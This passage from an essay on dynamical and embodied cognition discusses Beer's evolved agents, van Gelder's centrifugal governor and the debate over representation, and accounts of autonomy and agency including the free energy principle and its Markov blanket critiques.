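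Evolution may not scale either. *Sooner than Expected* (2016) used what was meant to be the simplest task on which ordinary evolutionary methods fail. An agent had to climb a gradient to the top, then switch to going down, then switch back. Neither an 11-neuron recurrent network nor a CTRNN evolved to do it. The paper attributes this to the fact that nothing protects a skill that has already evolved while the search works on the next one. Ashby had made the same calculation about his homeostat, and Brooks avoided the problem by never altering a finished layer. Years before that paper, Beer's group had evolved CTRNNs for a task that requires selective attention, which Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer analyse in *May We Have Your Attention*. That task is only slightly harder than telling circles from diamonds.

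Beer's main reply is that the agents are idealisations, like the frictionless planes with which Galileo studied motion, which isolate a principle that also holds on real slopes. He concedes that they are unlikely to make quantitative predictions about real animals. The comparison works less well than he suggests, because physicists know how to add friction back in, but nobody has a rule for adding the missing neurons. A single agent may also have quirks that others lack, as the difference between Beer's and Fitzpatrick's agents shows. Beer accepts this point and notes that his group overcame the problem for walking by comparing many successful controllers to find what they had in common. As of 2003, nobody had done this for the circle task.

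Another reply is to apply the method to real organisms. Eduardo Izquierdo and Beer modelled the roundworm *C. elegans*, starting from its known wiring diagram and using evolutionary search to find the unknown connection strengths that would make a simulated worm steer towards a chemical. Many different settings worked, which gave them a range of possible explanations to test on living worms. In *The dynamics of perception and action*, the psychologist William Warren applies a framework like Beer's to people bouncing a ball on a racquet, braking a car and walking towards a goal. He argues that stable behaviour comes from simple control laws and a structured environment. These are full-sized agents, but their tasks share the limitation of Kelso's finger experiments, because the ball, the road or the goal is nearly always in view.

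In a 2023 essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer wrote that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything. He thinks the useful proposal is a more specific one that adds the body, the surroundings, and what biologists know about nervous systems and living things. Weinstein has a related complaint, that researchers on embodied cognition have mostly used dynamical concepts as metaphors and still lack a rigorous mathematical theory.

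Beer's own 2003 list of dynamical systems included finite state machines and Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Shakey, with its wheels, camera and 170 logical statements, is therefore a dynamical system coupled to its rooms, just as the circle-catching agent is coupled to its environment. Beer's framework can describe agents with or without a central world model, so adopting it does not settle which kind to build or which kind evolution will produce.

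## The centrifugal governor and the dispute over what counts as a representation

Beer's framework does not by itself show that any agent lacks representations. The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to show directly that a machine can do a demanding job without them. Many cognitive scientists believed that thinking had to be computation, partly because they could imagine no alternative. In his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, van Gelder proposed the centrifugal governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, as an alternative model.

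### Two governors

Suppose a steam engine drives spinning machines through a flywheel. The engine speeds up when the boiler pressure rises and slows down when somebody connects another machine. A governor keeps the speed steady by opening and closing a throttle valve. Van Gelder first described a governor that a programmer might design:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
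3. If the two differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

This computational governor is a small sense-model-plan-act machine. It needs a speed meter, a pressure meter, devices for the calculations, something to move the valve, and an executive that runs the steps in order. Its parts exchange figures for speed and pressure.

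James Watt adapted his centrifugal governor from a device in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two arms with metal balls on their ends hang from hinges on the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

Van Gelder argued that representation, computation, operation in repeated steps, and specialised parts that send each other messages usually occur together. The computational governor has all four and, in his view, Watt's has none. He did not think the governor was a mind. Wheeler, who defended an early draft of the argument in 1993, connects the two by saying that regulating an engine and acting in the world both involve continuous interaction with changing surroundings. He reasons that if representation is too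 crude to describe the governor's interaction, it will also fail for the subtler interactions of people.

### The arms at rest and in motion

Let θ be the angle between an arm and the vertical, and let ω be the speed of the engine. The gearing makes the spindle turn n times as fast, at nω. The equation for the arm is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the arm's angular acceleration. The terms on the right describe how the spinning throws the arm outwards, gravity pulls it back down, and friction at the hinge slows it. The constants are the acceleration due to gravity g, the length of the arm l, and the amount of friction r.

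At equilibrium the arm is not moving or accelerating, so the left side and the friction term are both zero, and the outward throw exactly balances gravity. Dividing both by sin θ gives

cos θ = g/(l(nω)²)

If the arm is 0.5 metres long, g/l is 19.62. At a spindle speed of 5 radians per second, cos θ is 19.62/25, or 0.785, and the arm rests at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second, cos θ is 0.545 and the angle is about 57 degrees. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, and the arms hang straight down. As the speed rises past 4.4, the system goes through a bifurcation, in which the hanging position stops being an attractor and a raised position becomes one.

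At any steady speed above 4.4, then, someone could read the spindle speed from a scale painted beside the arms. This does not work while the arms are swinging in or out. Suppose the spindle speed jumps from 5 to 6 and stays there. The arms start at 38 degrees, the angle for a speed of 5, and accelerate outwards, so they are still moving when they reach 57 degrees, the angle for 6. Without friction they would swing to about 72 degrees, the resting angle for a speed of 8. With friction, the swings shrink until the arms settle at 57 degrees. In a working engine the speed changes too, because every change in the angle moves the valve.

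### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder took his account of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland, for whom a representation is a state that stands in for some other state of affairs under a general scheme, so that the system can behave appropriately towards it. Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the governor's arm angle is a representation. The philosopher William Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* in 1998.

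Van Gelder argues that the angle of the governor's arms matches the engine's speed only at equilibrium, whereas the governor matters most when the engine is out of equilibrium. Bechtel replies that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, and that any account of representation has to allow for error. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation-leak detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks because their function is to signal them.

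Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the angle and the speed each continuously determine how the other changes, and he thought "standing for" was too simple a notion to describe this. Bechtel sees no conflict, since one thing can stand in for another while also influencing it. A car's speedometer supports his view. People accept that it represents speed even though its reading lags behind the car's speed and also affects it, since a driver who sees a high reading slows down.

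The two philosophers agree that correlation alone does not make a state a representation. Bechtel also requires a user, another component that relies on the state because of the information it carries. In the governor, the user is the valve. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve by itself, so Watt added the arms to convert speed into an angle that a linkage could use. In Bechtel's view, the angle represents speed because the valve uses it.

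Van Gelder also pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the machine is so simple that nobody needs the word. Anyone who explains how the flywheel's speed changes the angle of the arms, and how that angle adjusts the valve, is already treating the angle as a stand-in for the speed.

Bechtel's replies on error and coupling seem right, so the equation for the arm does not rule out representation. But he establishes only a weak kind of representation, which he calls "very low-level". Like the rule robot's sensor reading, the arm angle never stands in for something absent. Bechtel also thinks dynamicists are right to ask whether each explanation of behaviour needs a more sophisticated kind.

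Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests another reason people hesitate to call the angle a representation. Every link in the governor is a push or a pull, and the arms force the valve shut instead of sending it a signal that the engine is running fast. He proposes that a part is a representation if the information it carries can be separated from the physical means of carrying it. The arms pass this test because an electrical speed sensor and a small motor could replace them. The test seems too broad, though, because an engineer could also replace a bicycle chain with a sensor on the pedals and a motor on the wheel, and few people would say that the chain represents pedalling.

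### The dynamical hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder set out his wider view as the dynamical hypothesis, with the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. Its two parts concern what agents are and how best to understand them:

- The nature hypothesis is that, whenever a person or other animal does something cognitive, the behaviour belongs to a dynamical system at the highest level relevant to explaining it.
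- The knowledge hypothesis is that scientists can and should understand cognition by building dynamical models and using the concepts that go with them, such as attractors and coupling.

Van Gelder took no position on whether digital computers could think.

To avoid the objection that everything is a dynamical system, he used a narrower definition than Beer's. Roughly, a system counts as dynamical if its variables are quantities and the distances between their values affect what it does. For example, an arm's angle of 38 degrees is closer to 40 than to 57, and the arm's motion depends on those distances. In STRIPS, "robot in R1" and "robot in R2" are different facts, with no distance between them that matters to the planner. So Shakey's planner is not a dynamical system at the level that explains its plans, although the electrical circuits that run it are.

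In van Gelder's picture, all the variables in a cognitive process change continuously and affect one another. An input alters a process that is already under way, and no final step delivers an answer. The exact timing of events is also part of the explanation, whereas a Turing machine's steps have a fixed order but no specified duration. According to Wheeler, the duration of each step in the computational governor is a practical detail as long as the machine is fast enough, but the timing of Watt's governor is tied to that of the engine.

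Wheeler mentions a possible counterexample, the programs with strict time limits that engineers write to control machinery. He replies that their extra complexity shows how awkwardly time fits into computation. That may be so, but electronic governors now regulate ordinary engines well by measuring and calculating many times a second. So the argument about timing is much stronger on the explanatory question than on the design question.

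### A weak exemplar and a narrow model

Van Gelder wanted the governor to do for his view what the Turing machine had done for the computational one. Eliasmith (1997) argues in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that it cannot. Theorists can prove that other devices are equivalent to a Turing machine because it is a mathematical object, but the governor is a physical device, and there is no comparable way to decide which other systems are "relevantly similar" to it. It also isn't a plausible building block for a brain, as a model neuron is. That leaves it as an analogy, and Eliasmith thinks neural network researchers had already made every point it was supposed to teach.

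Van Gelder's 1998 definition resolves part of this criticism. He identified dynamical systems by their quantities, so he no longer needed the governor as a standard. The hypothesis then depends on how well dynamical models explain particular abilities. Kelso's account of finger movements supports it well, but van Gelder also needed examples closer to thinking.

Tim van Gelder found dynamical models of cognition in the work of the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. In their decision field theory, a person's attention moves among the possible gains and losses of each option. An option's appeal at each moment raises or lowers the person's preference for it, and the person acts when a preference crosses a threshold. The theory can therefore predict how long a choice takes, whereas classical utility theory predicts only which option a rational person would choose.

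Van Gelder's 1995 paper relied on motivational oscillatory theory, a related model by Busemeyer and Townsend. They meant it to explain eating, and it has equations for motivation, consumption, preference and movement towards a single desired object. Eliasmith argues that this model is weak support for van Gelder, because Busemeyer and Townsend describe their own approach as computational and assume that a neural system carries out the computations. A model of one creature and one desired object also does little to show that dynamical models can explain high-level thought.

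The model also fits badly with the argument about the governor. Its preference variable stands for how much the agent wants something it doesn't yet have, so it is a better candidate for a representation than the arm angle. Van Gelder could accept this, because he thought dynamical models could contain representations in the form of states, attractors or trajectories. In 1998 he described the dynamicists who did without representation entirely as a small but influential group. But Eliasmith asks why the angle of the governor's arms is not a representation too if so many other things can be. Van Gelder's list of possible forms doesn't include a way to decide which things count.

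The 1998 paper appeared with replies from other researchers. Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps agreed that agents are dynamical systems, but argued that continuous quantities are physically too unreliable for complex thought. They concluded that the brain must use its dynamics to implement discrete states. The self-exciting neuron described earlier shows how this could work. Small disturbances die away, so the neuron reliably stays near one of its two attractors. Melanie Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, compared the dispute with one in evolutionary biology and argued that a full account of cognition would need both kinds of theory. She thought the main problem was to understand how structures that process information emerge in complex dynamical systems.

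Van Gelder had anticipated objections of this kind. He accepted that most cognition requires complex internal structure, but pointed to neural networks in which the arrangement of attractors or the order of bifurcations supplies that structure. He said it was an open empirical question whether brains work this way. He also allowed that if mental arithmetic turned out to be literal symbol manipulation, it would be an exception to his hypothesis. These concessions are reasonable, but they make it hard to refute the hypothesis by pointing to any single ability.

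### Can any equation count as computation?

Some critics thought the opposition between dynamics and computation was empty, because anyone can redescribe a dynamical system as a computer. They pointed out, for instance, that a digital computer can simulate the governor's equations. Van Gelder replied that a computer can also simulate the solar system, and that this doesn't make the solar system a computer.

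A better version of the charge is that the governor itself computes, since it converts engine speeds into valve openings according to a mathematical function. Wheeler accepts this description but thinks that implementing a function is far too weak a notion of computation to explain cognition. The computation at issue consists of manipulating representations. He also considers a machine that looks up the right valve opening in a table. That machine would still measure, look up and act in separate steps, unlike Watt's governor.

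But sometimes the redescription is informative. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer studied evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells predicted edible food. The pairing reversed without warning, and a good agent opened its mouth only for edible food. The simplest successful networks had three neurons. When the researchers sampled one network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into a few clusters. The network moved among the clusters like a finite state machine with two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food. The researchers cautioned that the finite state machine only summarised the network's normal operation and was not equivalent to its dynamics.

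The network's behaviour fell into clusters, so the computational summary captures something real about how the agent learns. The governor's motion has no comparable divisions, and under any steady load it approaches one equilibrium. Judging whether a computational description merely redescribes a system therefore requires checking, in each case, whether the system's own changes fall into the stages the description assigns.

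### Absent and abstract things

The inference from the governor to the mind has a more serious problem. Clark and Toribio's 1994 idea of representation-hungry tasks covers not only tasks involving absent things but also those involving present things that have little physically in common. Valuable objects, for example, may be made of gold, paper or paint, and no simple sensor responds to all and only the valuable ones. According to Hutson's account of their argument, an agent facing such a task has to recode what it senses to bring out the abstract feature.

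The governor faces neither difficulty, because the engine is always turning the spindle and a spinning arm responds directly to speed. Wheeler overlooks the tasks that people have and the governor doesn't when he reasons that a concept too crude for the governor must be even less useful for people. Van Gelder's argument still supports the narrower claim that close coupling may be enough when the relevant thing is present and easy to detect.

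Wheeler accepts that much behaviour is independent of immediate sensory input and that an explanation of it must mention internal states, but he denies that every internal state is a representation. Beer's example is an industrial column that separates a mixture into its components. The concentrations inside it affect what comes out later, and therefore the owner's profits, but they represent nothing about the company. Wheeler also describes a plant that follows the sun during the day and, about an hour before dawn, turns to face where the sun will rise. Some of his colleagues said that the plant must have a representation of the sun, and he took this as a sign that the word had become almost meaningless.

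The column is a good example, but the plant is less helpful to Wheeler. Its state before dawn guides it towards something its leaves can't detect yet, and it would presumably face the wrong way if somebody had turned its pot during the night. By the definition used for the map robot's floor plan, the plant has a better claim to having a representation than the governor does. Wheeler can still say that a chemical or mechanical account explains the plant completely, but the dispute is then about whether it is useful to call the state a representation, rather than whether it is one.

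### What the word adds

The philosopher Anthony Chemero, who has defended the dynamical side, grants that the governor can be described as using representations under a generous definition. But the equations are enough to predict everything the governor does, so he challenges representationalists to say what that description adds.

If the belt between the flywheel and the spindle slips so that the spindle turns at half the proper speed, an engine that should turn it at 6 radians per second turns it at 3. This is below the 4.4 needed to raise the arms, so they drop until they hang straight down, the valve opens fully and the engine races. Chemero can predict this by halving n in the equation. The representational account adds that the valve is responding to a false indication of the engine's speed. It also groups the slipping belt with other faults that cause trouble in the same way, such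 as a stiff hinge, and gives a mechanic reason to check everything between the flywheel and the arms. This adds no new predictions, but it helps people understand and repair the machine.

In 2010 Nielsen argued that representationalists should take an interest in Chemero's challenge and gave an answer on their behalf, after examining Bechtel's account of the governor. Naftali Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, thinks that philosophers, including van Gelder and Nielsen, have concentrated on the wrong equation. They analyse how the arms respond to the engine's speed, but the equation for the engine matters more:

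I dω/dt = P₁ − P

Here P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force from the load, and I is the resistance to changes in speed. The speed is steady only when P₁ equals P.

Suppose the engine is running steadily under a light load, with the arms at 57 degrees and the spindle turning at 6 radians per second. Workers then connect more looms, so the engine needs more steam. The valve can stay further open only if the arms stay lower. If the new load needs the valve opening that goes with 38 degrees, the spindle has to settle at 5 radians per second. The speed varies much less than this in real governors, but it has to fall at least a little, because the same arms both measure the speed and move the valve.

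Weinberger concludes that the governor keeps the engine's speed stable for each load and matches the steam supply to the load. This contradicts the nearly universal description of the governor as holding the engine at a constant speed. No part of it stores a desired speed. To return to the same speed under every load, a controller must also take account of past deviations from a target speed, as a car's cruise control does, so it has to keep track of the target. Engineers did not have such controllers until the 1920s.

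Weinberger's result weakens van Gelder's comparison, since the two governors van Gelder compares do different jobs. The computational one stores the desired speed and keeps correcting the valve until the error is gone, while Watt's settles at a slightly different speed whenever the load changes. Holding one exact speed under any load seems to need at least a stored target and some lasting effect of past errors.

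It also raises a difficulty for Bechtel. While the engine runs steadily, the arm angle corresponds to both load and speed, so the correspondence doesn't determine which one the angle represents. Bechtel can say that it represents speed because Watt installed the arms to register speed. But if the governor's function is to match steam to load, as Weinberger argues, someone could reply that the angle represents load. Bechtel can appeal to the designer's intentions here, but not for an animal's regulatory systems, which have no designer.

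### The tests compared

The table applies the main tests from this dispute to the governor's arm angle and to one of Allen's sonar readings, such as one metre to an obstacle straight ahead. Covariation is the minimal relation that Kirsh thought Brooks could not avoid. Clark and Toribio's criterion identifies tasks that call for representations, and Chemero's tests whether the word "representation" is useful.

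| Test | Governor's arm angle | Allen's sonar reading |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation: it changes along with the thing | Passes only at steady speeds above a minimum | Passes unless the echo is lost |
| Bechtel: another part uses it because of the information it carries | Passes, since the valve uses it | Passes, since Collide and Feelforce use it |
| Wheeler: separate parts communicate by passing it on | Fails, since the arms simply move the valve | Passes, since Sonar sends it as a message |
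| Hutson: the information is separable from the physical means | Passes, since an electrical sensor would do | Passes, since any code would do if the modules shared it |
| Clark and Toribio: the thing is absent or abstract | Fails | Fails, since the obstacle is there to be sensed |
| Chemero: the word adds something to a complete formal account | Adds no new predictions | Hard to apply, since the program already calculates with distances |

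Allen comes closer than the governor to passing Wheeler's test, even though people often cite the robot as evidence against representation. Its lowest layer measures, calculates and then acts, so it resembles the computational governor more than Watt's, except that it has no executive and no stored target. Brooks and van Gelder were therefore objecting to different things: Brooks rejected central models but accepted that a robot's parts could exchange numbers in discrete messages, while van Gelder's argument about the governor was directed at that kind of exchange.

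The tests give more similar results for Allen's running total of distance, which also meets Clark and Toribio's criterion, because the robot can no longer sense the journey that the total records.

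## How a self-maintaining system gets a boundary and goals

Beer's equations leave the modeller to decide where the agent ends. *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) treats this choice as conventional for its purposes. The equations also don't explain why any outcome is good or bad for the agent or its environment. For example, a river and its bed are coupled dynamical systems, since the water cuts the bed and the bed steers the water, but equations describing them wouldn't identify the river as the agent or drying up as a failure.

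Wheeler, in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* (1994), counts a system as adaptive only if it is useful to credit it with purposes connected to its survival, so moths qualify and rivers don't. He notices that some plants might qualify too, and excludes them by stipulation. His criterion leaves the observer to decide which systems are adaptive. Another approach, which started in biology, is to look for the boundary and the goals in the system itself.

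### Staying alive

In *Design for a Brain*, the book that explained the homeostat, Ashby bases an animal's goals on survival. An animal stays alive only while certain variables, which he calls its essential variables, stay within physiological limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one changes nothing important, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of variable apart by making large changes and seeing whether they fade, or grow until the animal has become something very different. The values an animal can survive make up its viable region, and Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Beer uses the same idea when he requires that an animal's trajectory keep it alive.

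Ashby's definition gives a standard of success that doesn't depend on what an experimenter wants, but it takes the animal for granted. The limits it uses come from observing members of a known species, and Ashby thought the line between organism and environment was partly arbitrary. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can count as part of the mechanic or part of the machinery.

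In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. The chemical reactions in a cell make its boundary, the membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, quote Varela's more general condition, organisational closure. Under this condition, a system's processes depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognisable unit.

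Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, add that the processes must be precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others. This rules out the river, because water would still flow downhill without its channel and the channel would remain without the water. A cell qualifies, because its reactions fail if its membrane bursts, and the membrane decays if the reactions stop. On this account, the cell's boundary depends on which processes need one another, so a modeller can draw it in the wrong place.

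### Three conditions for being an agent

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, combined self-production with Ashby's idea of viability. Their agent is a self-maintaining organisation that regulates its coupling with the environment according to norms set by its own conditions for survival. It has to meet three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by rebuilding its membrane.
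- Interactional asymmetry: the system changes how it and its surroundings interact, instead of only undergoing the interaction.
- Normativity: the system makes these changes to satisfy a norm that comes from its own organisation, so it can fail by its own standard.

Asymmetry was the hardest to define. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about which side influences the other don't settle it either, because somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it are physically almost alike on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a third equation to a pair like Beer's. In outline it is

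Δp = H(S)

where S is the state of the agent and p stands for some of the conditions that govern the coupling. At certain times, the agent's own state changes those conditions. With a few muscle movements, the diver goes from standing on solid ground to free fall. The authors concede that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so some of the arbitrariness they wanted to remove is still there.

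The first four rows of the table give their own verdicts, and the last two apply their conditions to machines.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent in this interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the physics alone drives it | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No, the tremor serves no norm of the person's | No |
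| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother does the warming | Yes, the warmth keeps it viable | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roomba cleaning a floor | No | Yes, it turns when it hits something | No, its makers chose the task | No |
| Thermostat heating a house | No | Partly, it switches the heating on and off | No, the householder sets the temperature | No |

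A Roomba that drives back to its dock when its battery is low comes closest to having a norm of its own, as Walter's tortoise did. But its parts don't produce one another, and it can sit in a cupboard for months with a flat battery and work again after charging, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down. For Barandiaran and colleagues, returning to a set value isn't enough to give a system a goal, because a thermostat that let the house freeze would not be harmed. Ashby, by contrast, called a thermostat's behaviour goal-seeking because the temperature of the bath it controls follows the setting as if the setting were a goal. He said the same of a pendulum, which always swings back towards the centre.

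Their bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to treat a mechanism, such as a reflex, that helps an organism but operates independently of the rest of it. They also argue that no single part may regulate on behalf of the whole, though they find this requirement hard to state precisely.

### A simulated cell that can starve

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, built a simulation to show where such norms could come from. They argue that earlier models were incomplete. In some, the programmer set the limits of survival, and in others the limits came from the chemistry but no behaviour responded to them.

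The model cell has two quantities. A is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up its metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A can combine with one of F to make three of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A decays. With the values that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the rule is

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The three terms are growth, the backward reaction and decay. If F stays at 1.4, the cell has two attractors, one at A = 0, where it is dead, and one at about A = 7.57, where it makes new material as fast as it loses it. The tipping point between them is at about A = 1.76. A cell that starts with A = 2 gains 2.8 from growth and loses 2.6, so A rises to the living state. A cell that starts with A = 1.5 loses more than it gains and dies. When F falls below about 1.09, a bifurcation removes the living attractor, and if F stays that low, the cell will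 die however much A it has.

Suppose F drops from 1.4 to 1.0 when A is 5. The cell is still alive but shrinking, in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the precarious region. If F returns to 1.4 before A falls to 1.76, which takes about 4.7 time units, the cell recovers. After that, it needs F above 1.4 to recover. Eventually it enters a terminal region, where food can't rise fast enough to save it, for example because the membrane limits how quickly food can enter.

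The researchers chose the reactions and their speeds, but they did not set the cell's limits directly. Those limits follow from the reactions. The model also allows degrees of failure. For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady rise in food that would save the cell, and they call the resulting map the normative field. The required rise is small for a cell with plenty of A and large for one that has nearly run out.

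They then let the cell swim over a surface where food is densest in the middle. One version copies the bacterium *E. coli*, swimming straight ahead while food is increasing and tumbling to a random new direction when it is decreasing. The other always heads in the direction where food increases fastest. Behaviour counts as norm-following if its effect on the food supply correlates positively with the normative field. With movement added, they identify an adaptive region, which depends on both the cell and its surroundings.

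In the first version, the rule for swimming depends only on food, so it is the same for a starving cell and a well-fed one. The chemistry sets the norm, but the programmers made the cell follow it. The cell has no map and just compares the current food level with the level a hundredth of a time unit earlier. That earlier reading is about the smallest representation an agent could have. Barandiaran and colleagues had made a similar point about real *E. coli*, which has no access to its own movement through space and detects a food gradient only as a changing intensity. On this account, an agent can have goals without a world model.

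### Do cells really have norms?

David Hume argued that no number of facts about what something does can show what it ought to do. Barandiaran and Egbert reply, following Kant, that a norm is a condition that makes the system's existence possible. Ruth Millikan's rival view, which they describe as the mainstream one, traces norms to natural selection, so a mechanism is supposed to do whatever it was selected to do. The two views differ on a cell that chemists assemble from scratch. On Millikan's view it has no norms because it has no ancestors, but on Barandiaran and Egbert's view it does, because it can starve. A worker bee that dies after stinging an intruder is harder for their view to explain, because natural selection favoured the behaviour even though it kills the bee.

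Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo raise a more basic objection: they find it deeply paradoxical to attribute norms to agents that have no social life. They draw on Wittgenstein, who argued that a person alone could not tell following a rule from merely seeming to follow it. They think it is often more illuminating to speak of dispositions. A sugar cube, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water but does nothing right or wrong when it dissolves.

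The simulation can't refute that objection, because the tipping point at 1.76 is a fact about chemistry, which a critic can accept without calling it a norm. It does show that the difference between surviving and not surviving exists whether or not anyone observes it, unlike the difference between a clean floor and a dirty one.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston approached the same problem through statistics. His free energy principle starts with a dynamical system and ends with a description of it in terms of beliefs, so it offers something to both traditions. According to *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), the dynamical description and the belief description are mathematically equivalent for a system that has a statistical boundary and stays within its characteristic range of states.

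The boundary is a Markov blanket. Friston divides the relevant states into four groups. For a bacterium, the internal states might be its chemistry, the external states the surrounding water, the sensory states its receptors and the active states its swimming machinery. The sensory and active states form the blanket if, for someone who already knows them, learning the internal states gives no further information about the external ones, and vice versa.

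The principle then treats each internal state as if it encoded an estimate of what is outside. In plain words, the core formula is

free energy = surprise + error of the estimate

Surprise measures how improbable the blanket's present state is for a system of this kind. The error measures how far the encoded estimate is from the best estimate the blanket allows. Friston claims that the internal and active states tend to change in ways that lower the sum of the two.

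Suppose a bacterium spends 90 per cent of its time in water rich in food, and that its one receptor is occupied 80 per cent of the time in rich water and 20 per cent in poor water. Over its life, the receptor is empty 26 per cent of the time. When it is empty, the best estimate that the water is rich falls from 90 per cent to 69 per cent. In bits, with these made-up numbers:

| Receptor | Encoded chance that the water is rich | Surprise | Error | Free energy |
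|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 90%, not yet updated | 1.94 | 0.18 | 2.12 |
| Empty | 69% | 1.94 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Occupied, after swimming to food | 97% | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

The first drop in free energy corresponds to perceiving, and the second to acting. The bacterium's "goal" is whatever state is normal for it, so it is drawn to rich water because such bacteria are usually found there. Barandiaran and Egbert instead base their norms on what keeps a cell alive, and they cite the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who rejected statistical normality as a starting point for defining illness. The two standards usually give the same result, because an organism that spent most of its time in deadly conditions would not survive.

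### Is the blanket really there?

In 2021 Vicente Raja and his colleagues called the argument the "Markov blanket trick". According to *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), they objected that an analyst who imposes a blanket afterwards can redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the principle's claims hard to falsify. They also argued that some interesting systems have no blanket, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

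*One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts that this last argument is valid but rejects its premise. As systems gain more variables, the probability of finding a blanket between some of their parts approaches 1. That helps the principle cover more systems, but it also strengthens the first objection, because if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one can't distinguish a bacterium from a river.

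Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of the blanket. They also found that a crucial step in the derivation, which rewrites the equations of motion, is not generally correct without assumptions that nobody had stated, and they gave a counterexample to the original central result. They did not think these problems showed that the general idea was worthless.

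Another difficulty concerns living things. Early work on the principle assumed that if the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through a boundary, the boundary will be a Markov blanket. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues from two standard models that this doesn't necessarily follow for systems away from equilibrium, which include everything alive. The inside and outside can both carry traces of the boundary's earlier states that its present state may no longer reveal. A cell's membrane can therefore physically separate the cell from its surroundings without being a Markov blanket.

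Defenders have mostly replied by defining the principle's scope more exactly. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents it as a method for "things", which it defines by their blankets, and says that the principle doesn't apply to systems without blankets. It relies on a conjecture that all sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random systems have blankets, and on a proof for many such systems. It also concedes that applying the principle to some simple linear systems yields nothing particularly interesting. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the hope of using the mathematics to determine which systems are agents.

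*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) responds to the objection that organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving boundaries. It attributes the problem to the earlier focus on static blankets and proposes dynamic ones. A sugar molecule that enters a cell could then count first as external, next as part of the boundary, and finally as internal. This fixes the problem with the older definition, but flames and whirlpools also exchange matter with their surroundings, so a moving blanket doesn't single out living things either.

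Even where the derivation works, it shows only that somebody can describe the internal states as estimates. Müller's hanging rock also carries information about the weather, for anyone who reads it that way. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a good regulator must be a model, which is a claim about what regulation requires. Friston's description applies to anything with the right statistics, whether or not it regulates anything well. The principle gives the two traditions a common language, but by itself it doesn't show that a bacterium uses its chemistry because that chemistry represents the water outside.

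### What the account asks of artificial agents

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for a model of agency. It needs more than a loop of sensing and acting. It should not only satisfy norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising a fixed function. And it should include some feedback from the agent's behaviour to its own maintenance, so that the agent benefits or suffers from what it does. Beer's circle-catching agent fails the last two conditions, because Beer chose how it was scored and missing a circle did it no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a model can usefully explore one aspect of agency without meeting all three.

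They don't require artificial agents to be alive. In their view, living organisation is sufficient for agency, but a self-sustaining pattern of brain activity or a habit might also qualify. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses this possibility to argue that groups of people, and people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Vernon and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy (how far a system sets its own goals and copes with uncertainty) from constitutive autonomy (how it keeps itself in existence). A robot can have a fair amount of behavioural autonomy without any constitutive autonomy.

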